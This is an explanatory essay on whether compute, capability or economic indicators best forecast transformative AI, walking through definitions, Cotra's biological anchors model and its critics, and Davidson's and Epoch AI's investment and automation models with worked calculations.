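# Whether compute, capability or economic indicators best forecast transformative AI

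## What counts as transformative AI, and three kinds of indicator

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that was deciding in 2016 how much attention AI deserved. Forecasters have argued ever since about when such AI will arrive. Nobody has a track record of predicting it, because it has not happened yet. Forecasters therefore reason from things they can measure today, and they disagree about which to trust.

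The indicators fall into three kinds. Input indicators track what goes into AI, chiefly computing power ("compute") and the money that buys it. Capability indicators track what AI systems can do. Economic indicators track AI's effects on growth, productivity, wages and markets. Each kind has forecasters who give it the most weight, and a growing group watches how much AI speeds up AI research, which spans all three kinds. These groups disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they are not all forecasting the same thing.

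### Several events under one name

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) originally defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky conceded that this left a lot to judgment and added a more detailed version, under which AI counts if it meets any one of three descriptions. The first is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is AI that can do, unaided and at about the cost of a human, the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages. The third is a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly. The definition therefore mixed capability with consequence from the start, since the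 jobs test covers what machines can do and at what price, but the weapons test depends on their effect on the world.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system that excelled at science but was very bad at many other things could still be transformative.

The scale of change meant by "transformative AI" is easy to underrate. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser complained that readers kept hearing the term as "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase people use for much smaller changes. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. This history doesn't provide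 a test for future changes, though. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that even with Karnofsky's examples, it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

One way to define transformative AI is by the economic growth rate it would produce. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's main forecast of transformative AI in 2020, explained her threshold in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. Growth rose tenfold, from roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1% after it, and another tenfold rise from today's 2 to 3% would bring it to 20 to 30%. Forecasters call growth of about 30% or more "explosive". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes 2.07% a year as the historical trend for the world economy. At that rate output doubles in about 34 years,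 while at 30% it doubles in a little over two and a half.

Economists have set a much lower bar than Cotra's. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, require total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain) to grow at least 3 to 5 times as fast as its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports.

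Other forecasters have chosen an earlier target, a development they expect to trigger the rest. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) focused on AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky argued that a shortage of human minds limits innovation, and that systems able to replace those minds and build more of themselves would end the shortage.

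A still narrower definition covers only AI that automates AI research. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the 25% is arbitrary and defines three other points on the same scale. At "adequacy", AIs left alone would make some progress, however slow. At "parity", losing the AIs would hurt progress more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would help progress. Farming has not reached even adequacy after centuries of mechanisation, because tractors would sit idle without people. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone that covers only programming, called the Automated Coder. It is reached once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software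 engineers than give up AI for coding.

These events could be months or decades apart, and forecasters disagree about the gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". They explain that full automation requires deployment as well as capability, which is a reasonable but partial explanation. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, and it is hard to believe that deployment alone would take another 69 years, so some of the gap must come from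 the wording of the questions.

Cotra estimates that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, even for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. But agreeing on a definition would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who use the same data and definition still reach very different conclusions.

### From compute to economic output

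The events and the indicators both fit on one causal chain:

compute → capability → use → economic output

Developers use compute to train AI systems, the systems gain capabilities, people and firms use those capabilities, and the effects appear in economic output. Sarma and colleagues treat the last three steps as stages (a capability exists, organisations deploy it, society measurably changes) and compute as a supplementary measure.

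Input indicators belong to the first link in the chain and capability indicators to the second. The latter include scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Adoption figures and AI companies' revenue belong to the third link, and growth, productivity and capital's share of income to the fourth. The speed-up of AI research belongs to more than one link because it is a use of AI that produces better AI. Anyone who thinks this feedback is strong has less reason to wait for evidence from the fourth link.

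Each of these steps can be slow. A company may hold back a system for legal or strategic reasons. Even after release, its effects can be limited. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises work by the economist Ben Jones showing that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would constrain innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Economists' usual historical example is electricity, which was first adopted two to four decades before productivity rose across American manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues cite the research on this lag but doubt that it applies to AI, since software spreads through the cloud almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Capable AI might also help with its own deployment.

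A final delay comes between output and the statistics. In Agrawal and colleagues' volume, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that GDP systematically misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Some of AI's economic effects might therefore never appear in GDP.

An indicator's place on the chain gives only a rough idea of its timing. Interest rates are economic data, from the far end of the chain, but they depend on what people expect. People who expect a far higher income have little reason to save now and will want a higher return for doing so. If investors saw transformative AI coming, real interest rates could therefore rise before any growth arrives.

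### The vocabulary of compute

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and forecasters measure training compute as the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a hundred days, and ten thousand such chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^25.

Compute growth, like economic growth, can be expressed as a doubling time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year (cited in Sarma et al.), which means it doubles every five to six months.

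Besides adding hardware, developers learn to do more with the same chips. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a test score took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach last year and takes 3 × 10^24 this year, algorithmic progress was threefold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by these gains, so a developer with four times the chips and algorithms three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

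Effective compute depends partly on a measure of capability, so it isn't a pure input. As AI Futures notes, nobody can say how much less compute a new algorithm needs for "the same performance" without first choosing a measure of performance. Any flaws in that measure carry over into effective compute. AI Futures now displays its forecasts by default on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI makes by combining many benchmarks.

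Test-time compute is the compute a trained model uses while it works on a problem. If a model uses 10^12 FLOP for each word it writes, a thousand words of reasoning take 10^15 FLOP and a hundred thousand words take 10^17, with no further training. The longer attempt may succeed where the shorter one fails, so the same model can have different abilities depending on the amount of test-time compute, and a count of its training compute does not capture the difference.

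### What an indicator needs

The first requirement is enough lead time for someone to act on the indicator. Compute provides good lead time because computing infrastructure takes years to order and build, and much of its growth is visible in advance as construction and spending.

An indicator's lead time is useful only if the indicator has a stable link to the event. Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient, and the amount of capability that a given amount of compute produces may change. AI Futures used the time horizon to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, but came to regard this as a weak method, partly because it is unclear what length of task corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite length does. It prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, because that is closer to what the milestone means.

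Productivity growth can also be only loosely linked to AI. Syverson (2026) finds that American productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. He judges AI unlikely to have been the sole initial cause, because the acceleration began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy and coincided with a burst of business formation and job-switching from the pandemic. AI may be contributing by now.

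An indicator must also be something people can measure promptly and in a way that others can check. Uplift is worse than the time horizon in this respect. AI Futures relies partly on surveys in which an AI company's employees estimate their own acceleration, and it suspects that they overestimate. Compute is easier to observe from outside, though developers keep some of the key figures secret.

Last, an indicator should stay reliable after people start paying attention to it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Sarma and colleagues recount how Meta submitted to a public leaderboard a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the one it released. Developers can also game input thresholds by arranging their training to stay just under a regulatory limit. Even without gaming, tests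 become less useful as models improve, which is known as saturation. On MMLU, a 2020 test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. After that, the leading models clustered in the high 80s, and their scores hardly distinguished them.

Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and capital investment as highly robust signals, and forecasts of economic impact as weak ones. The ratings cover how consistent and independent each signal is, and explicitly exclude how accurately it predicts a date.

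### Dating an event and confirming it

To forecast when a distant event will happen, a forecaster needs a quantity that already follows a steady trend and a guess at the level where the event occurs. Compute offers both. The biological anchors model, for instance, estimates when developers will be able to afford to train an AI on the scale of the human brain. Even a very inaccurate guess at the required compute can be useful. If compute grows fourfold a year and the guess is too low by a factor of a thousand, the forecast will be about five years early (4^5 = 1,024), provided that the growth continues, which is a decent result for an event thirty years away.

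When compute reaches the estimated requirement, we still cannot tell whether transformative AI has arrived, because the true requirement might be a thousand times larger or smaller than the estimate.

Growth statistics, by contrast, give late but clear evidence. In one scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, built on a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the world economy grows at its usual 2.07% until the end of 2026, then at 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. Someone who watched only GDP would see nothing unusual until the change was under way, but a year of 15% global growth would be very hard to explain by anything other than transformative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) deliberately favors direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators". As of July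 1, 2026, it had found no decisive evidence of transformation.

Capability measures fall in between, and they confirm an event only if people agree on what the event is. After the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that it met OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence and asked for clearer milestones. Even a clear milestone can be missed. Cotra expects that nobody will notice when AI first becomes adequate for AI research, because no company would hand its research over to systems that could only just manage it.

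It also matters whether one wants to confirm that a transformation has become inevitable or that its effects have arrived. Muehlhauser notes in a footnote that by 1810 the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, although most of it had yet to arrive. An observer in 1810 who waited to see the effect in living standards would eventually have had good evidence, but long after the outcome was no longer in doubt.

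## The compute case: the biological anchors model

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecasts when transformative AI will arrive by estimating the year in which a developer could afford the compute to train it. The paper focuses on one route, a single very large model whose copies would together be transformative. The forecast needs estimates of how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and of how quickly the amount a developer can afford will grow. Cotra based the first estimate on biology because the human brain was the one existing proof that general intelligence is possible.

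### Why forecast from compute

People who forecast from compute start by noting that researchers invented many of the algorithms behind modern AI decades before they had enough compute to run them at the scale where they work well. *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's model, adds that training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown 44-fold since 2012. The comparison is rough because the 44-fold figure comes from a single image-recognition test. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that new models more often take the lead because of larger neural networks and more powerful computers than because of new ideas.

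Compute is also convenient to forecast with because it has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack, and because the chip supply chain limits how fast it can grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* used bottlenecks in that chain to project a tenfold rise in the world's AI-relevant compute between March 2025 and December 2027.

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives the strongest statement of this position. It argues that the availability of useful compute is the most important factor in AI progress and will probably remain so, and it gives transformative AI a 47% chance of arriving before 2043. Its claim about capabilities is more guarded. It expects them to be fairly predictable at least over short periods, whereas Cotra's model has to hold for decades.

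### How much compute a transformative model needs

For four of her six anchors, Cotra used one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a human takes in during one second. For a language model, that is the time needed to process three or four words. H is the effective horizon length, explained below. The last term is the number of data points the model must learn from. It depends on P, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Cotra put K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8, so a model with twice the parameters needs about 74% more data.

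Cotra based F on the human brain. Her central estimate was that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and she multiplied this by ten because engineers' designs would probably be less efficient than evolution's. That makes F about 10^16. She then worked out P from the neural networks of the day, which performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran. A model that kept pace with human speech and reactions would need to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. This gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, which she centred on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

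The effective horizon length is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This takes within about a second for predicting the next word, but might take months for running a research project, in which case every data point requires months of computation.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and she gave arguments for both short and long horizons. Much valuable work seems to need only a short one. An automated customer-service agent mostly has to produce sensible English and respond to the customer's last remark, so it could learn from much less than a whole call at a time. But she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and the systems of 2020 were far less efficient. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years,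 and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, was trained on 400,000 years of game time. Animals' ability to learn quickly presumably came from evolution, where feedback comes once a generation, which suggests a horizon of months or years.

Developers might avoid such long horizons. Human overseers can reward a step that they expect to help later, and a model can build long decisions out of short pieces of reasoning. Some skills might carry over from short tasks to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do from small sums to large ones. Strength at short-horizon skills can also make up for weakness at longer ones. OpenAI's bot for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes in matches that last about twenty, yet it played strongly, largely because it was excellent at fast combat, though mediocre at strategy. Cotra supposed that a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills,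 the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. Raising the share from 20% to 80% shortens the average horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes, which cuts the compute requirement by a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

She therefore split the neural-network anchor into three, with typical horizons of about half a minute, nine hours and a year. In the one-year version, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters requires about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. Each data point takes a year (3.2 × 10^7 seconds) at 10^16 FLOP per second. Multiplying the data points, seconds and FLOP per second gives about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, close to the median of 10^38 that she obtained from full probability distributions.

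| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
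| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra estimated total compute directly instead of using the formula. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. She raised this a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", because existing AI systems needed far more experience than a human gets. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. The total is 10^41 FLOP over the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared.

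The genome anchor keeps the formula but sets P to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. It is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes, which then grew into large brains. Cotra doubted that engineers could soon do the same. She calculated that if they could, training a small model to learn new video games as fast as a person does would have cost only two or three million dollars, and nobody had managed it.

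She then discounted amounts of compute that companies could already afford. AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and roughly $1 million to train. If a transformative model cost that little, some company would presumably have built one, so she ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP and gave less probability to those up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28. It also brought economic evidence into a model of inputs, since the argument relies on earnings that AI had not yet produced by 2020.

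Cotra made clear that the weights are judgments. She gave a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and 80% for the long-horizon network, though she could see how someone might put the long-horizon figure nearer a third. The three anchors that need the least compute get 35% between them and the medium-horizon network gets another 30%, so the median falls in the medium-horizon range.

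### When developers could pay for it

Three trends determine how much compute a developer can afford, and Epoch AI sets out what Cotra assumed about each:

- **Algorithms.** The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a ceiling that differs between anchors.
- **Prices.** The cost of a FLOP halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling about a millionfold.
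- **Spending.** The budget of the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

The spending ceiling is high but has near-precedents. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of American GDP and NASA, during the Apollo programme, at about 0.8%, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*

Cotra expected training budgets to rise sharply between 2020 and 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so the model starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Some forecasters at the time thought this growth was far too fast. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with those from a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022. The tournament's median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost about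 $35 million.

The rest is arithmetic. If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, then after *n* years it has grown by *g^n*. Setting that equal to the gap between what is needed and what is available, and taking logarithms, gives

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

If transformative AI requires 10^33 FLOP, and training compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and multiplies by 3.6 each year, compute must grow by a factor of 10^10. That would take log(10^10) / log(3.6) = 10 / 0.556, or about 18 years, so training compute would reach the requirement around 2038.

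*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra's expected growth rate as 3.6 times a year. Her trends from 2025 onwards are slower. They have three components whose growth rates add up, as Open Philanthropy notes of the same components in a later model. In doublings per year, these are 0.4 from algorithms (the middle of her range), 0.4 from prices and 0.5 from spending. The total of 1.3 doublings means growth of about 2.5 times a year. A factor of 10^10 is about 33 doublings, which would take 26 years at this rate instead of 18.

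With the same growth, compute rises from her actual starting point of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 after about 20 years, in the mid-2040s. The full model has a somewhat later median because it also includes anchors that require more compute and the ceilings on each trend.

According to Epoch AI's summary, the full model gives transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled her estimate for 2036 as roughly 15%. The probability cannot exceed 90%, because she assumed that transformative AI would not come this century if even the evolution anchor underestimated the compute required.

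These numbers depend heavily on the choice of inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes the report's own estimates for 2036, which range from 2% on conservative assumptions to 45% on aggressive ones, with a best guess of 18%. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, which released the work for comment, that the particular estimates were "very much in flux" and that most of her effort had gone into the structure.

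### Bounding the date

Holden Karnofsky used the model publicly but did not think it showed when transformative AI would arrive. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasted it with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on the temperature. Cotra's calculation leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. It treats compute as the only serious obstacle and assumes that developers would train one enormous model by trial and error, and he thought neither was likely. Suitable training data might be very hard to get, which would delay transformative AI, or someone might find a far more efficient design, which would bring it sooner.

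He used the model to judge which probabilities were reasonable. It projected that by 2060 developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and by then they would have had forty years to solve the other problems. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, though he could understand an answer anywhere between 25% and 75%. He put the chance at two in three by 2100 and at least 10% by 2036, and he had little sympathy for anyone whose 2036 estimate was above 50%.

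The argument is better at limiting how late transformative AI might be than how early. Epoch AI points out that a date for the brute-force route is a kind of soft upper limit, since any route that needs less compute would get there sooner. The calculation doesn't rule out such a route, so to set his limit for 2036, Karnofsky had to add a separate judgment, that he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach within fifteen years.

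A contributor to the forum discussion *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines?* objects that the evolution anchor, Cotra's upper limit, leaves out the compute needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. Including it could push the anchor well above 10^41. The effect on the median would be small, because the evolution anchor carries only a tenth of the weight.

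### Yudkowsky and the trouble with brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), an account of the dispute, presents two of his arguments as especially persuasive.

One objection is that the compute used by brains or evolution is a poor guide to the compute AI needs, because engineers and natural selection work so differently. Some of the best evidence for this is in Cotra's own report. Training AlphaStar took less compute than she estimates evolution used in one second. She points out that if the same compute produced the same ability in both cases, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. She offers this as a reason to think the evolution anchor overestimates the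 compute AI needs. It does support that conclusion, but it also means that the exchange rate between biological and artificial compute can be wrong by an enormous factor.

A partial defence is that the three network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, use the brain only to set the size of the model and take the rest from machine learning. Another, from a reply in *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines?*, is that for decades the brain was the only intelligent system anyone could measure, whereas researchers can now see directly how AI systems' skills vary with resources.

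Yudkowsky's other argument is that a new paradigm would invalidate the calculation. Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute required. Yudkowsky replied that if algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since the years before deep learning, the older techniques with 50 times the compute should match anything deep learning could do in 2021. He clearly thought they could not. Similarly, a fall in the cost of flying does not describe what changed between 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, and 1920, when many people could.

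Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI and how the report's compute estimates bear on an overall forecast. His answer is fair, but if the estimates leave so much out, a median of 2050 is less informative than it appears.

The two men also disagreed less than the tone of their dispute suggests. A new paradigm that used compute more efficiently would bring the date forward, so it would not contradict the upper limit. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought that if the existing approach would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find a better one. According to Astral Codex Ten, progress up to early 2026 came from the existing approach after all, but was faster than Cotra's model implied.

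### Nostalgebraist and the weak parameters

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted the framework for the sake of argument and asked which numbers most affected the result. His answer, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, was Moore's Law, the long decline in the price of computing. If prices fall for long enough, a developer can eventually afford any amount of compute, even enough to rerun animal evolution, so the elaborate anchors hardly matter. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's is still useful because it turns the assumption of falling prices into a date.

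As a rough test, removing the fall in prices from the waiting-time formula lengthens the 26-year wait above to 37 years, so Moore's Law matters, but so do spending and algorithms. Over the whole century, nostalgebraist is closer to right, because Cotra allowed prices to fall about a millionfold, while even a rise in the largest budget from $1 billion to $1 trillion would contribute only a factor of a thousand.

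He also noted briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress had little support. Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can optimise directly than on a task nobody has yet achieved.

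That adjustment seemed reasonable, but it lengthened the wait from 20 years, with algorithms improving at the original 16-month rate, to 26. A hundredfold error in the compute requirement, the subject of most of her report, would move the date by only about five years. Later measurements found that algorithms were improving even faster than the original rate.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, identified a related flaw two years after the report appeared. Cotra gave the compute requirement a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude but used single values for the halving times of prices and algorithms. This made the model overconfident, and it probably understated the chance of very early transformative AI.

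## Compute models that add investment, automation and growth

In Cotra's model, spending, chip prices and algorithms follow fixed trends regardless of what AI can do. This assumption becomes less plausible as AI improves. A system that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work would attract enormous investment, and developers would surely use it to design chips and algorithms. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, keeps Cotra's assumption that some amount of compute is enough to train transformative AI, but lets AI's growing usefulness change the trends.

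### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority.

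The 20% milestone is worth about $10 trillion a year, since the world economy produces about $100 trillion and roughly half of that pays for labour. Davidson thought the AI of early 2023 could automate less than 1%.

Automating a task requires AI that is good enough at it and enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. The chips used to train a large model can help meet the second requirement, because they can also run many copies of the model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^32 FLOP over four months, or about 10^7 seconds. Its chips must perform 10^25 FLOP per second. If one copy of the model needs 10^16 FLOP per second to run, a tenth of those chips can run 100 million copies.

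The most important number in the model is the effective-compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, but he found anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

The argument for a small gap comes from biology. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times larger on three times the data takes roughly ten times the compute. If even a well-trained chimpanzee could not do 20% of our cognitive tasks, a tenfold increase in compute might cover the whole gap. But the gap could be large if AI uses strengths that people lack, such as a vast memory and no need for sleep, to take over 20% of tasks by methods that are useless for the rest. Machines have already taken over most of the work that people did in 1700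 without coming close to doing everything.

### How automation feeds back

Davidson first calculated how fast human investment in software, chips and training runs would close the gap alone. Effective training compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers could still increase their share of the world's AI chips, and by about 0.4 a year after that. At an average of 0.5 a year, closing the gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

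His main model then adds two pieces of standard economics. The first links research spending to progress in chips and software, on the assumption that each improvement is harder to find than the last. The second is a production function, a formula for how much an economy or a research field produces from its inputs:

output = (average of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of labour, human or artificial, that goes into task *i*, and ρ sets how easily one task can substitute for another. When ρ is negative, the tasks depend on each other, and those with the least labour limit total output. If ρ = −0.5 and AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of the tasks while labour for the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. With half the tasks automated it rises fourfold, and with 90% a hundredfold. The gain is finite as long as some tasks still need human labour, but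 it grows steeply as their share shrinks.

Automation creates a feedback loop in these models. A larger training run produces AI that can do more tasks, including some in chip design and software research. This speeds up research and grows the economy, so developers can afford an even larger run with better chips and algorithms.

Davidson reported how each addition changed his answer:

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
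|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple estimate | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more realistic bottlenecks | 12 |
| With automation of research and the economy | 5 |
| Median over many combinations of inputs | 3 |

The last row comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from probability distributions. This largely avoids the flaw that Hobbhahn found in Cotra's forecast. The median drops to three years partly because the gap cannot exceed the distance between existing training runs and full automation, which rules out large gaps whenever the requirement is low. Some draws also let AI take over its own research earlier than other work. The results range from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 at the 90th.

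Davidson's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2043, ten years earlier than he gets from Cotra's model with the same compute requirements. He attributes the difference to larger training budgets, AI's help with research and the possibility of using huge amounts of compute to run models as well as train them.

The requirement for full automation strongly affects the speed of the transition as well as its date. If the requirement is low, the gap is probably small, and developers will reach the 20% milestone while still using a small share of the world's chips. They could then cross much of the gap just by using more chips. When Davidson lowered his median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, his own probability that the transition would take less than a year rose from about 25% to 40%. The acceleration is more robust than the date, because removing it generally requires a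 user to assume very severe bottlenecks, research that gains almost nothing from extra workers, or a whole set of conservative inputs.

### GATE and the decision to invest

In Davidson's model, investment rises at rates that he chose based on history. A larger economy spends more, but the model doesn't account for whether the spending is worthwhile. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, introduced a model that does. It has three modules, which cover compute, automation and the wider economy.

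The compute module calculates how much effective compute results from spending on chips, research into better chips and research into better software. Unlike hardware improvements, which benefit only new chips, software improvements also benefit every chip already in use. Rapid expansion is expensive because factories and specialised equipment take years to build, and about 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

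The automation module maps effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), uses three numbers for this. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. It can do all of them at 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure taken from Cotra's biological anchors. The share begins to rise at about 10^30.5, six orders of magnitude below full automation. Between those two points,

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − 30.5) / 6

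where C is effective training compute and the logarithm is to base 10. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore automates another 15% of all tasks, and at 10^33.5 FLOP the share is 55%.

Test-time compute can replace some training compute. By default, using 100 times more compute at run time has the same effect as using 10 times more in training, up to a limit. The run-time compute needed to replace one worker also varies by task, from about 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest. An amount of compute that could run far more digital workers than the easy tasks need may therefore run very few on the hard ones.

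The third module adds these digital workers to the human ones, task by task. It combines the tasks with the same kind of production function as Davidson's, with ρ at −0.65, and then adds buildings and machinery:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is world output, T is the combined labour, K is the stock of ordinary capital, and A is all other technology, which stays constant.

An imaginary planner makes every decision. At each moment it divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, and divides compute between training models and running them. Its aim is to maximise the total value of consumption over all future years:

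total value = ∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and g is population growth. The discount rate β, set at 5% a year, makes later consumption count for less. The parameter η, set at 1.45, makes an extra dollar count for less as people get richer; when consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to a little over a third of what it was. Both settings favour consuming now over investing for a richer future. But the world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour, so a planner who knows that AI will eventually do all of it still has good reason to invest quickly.

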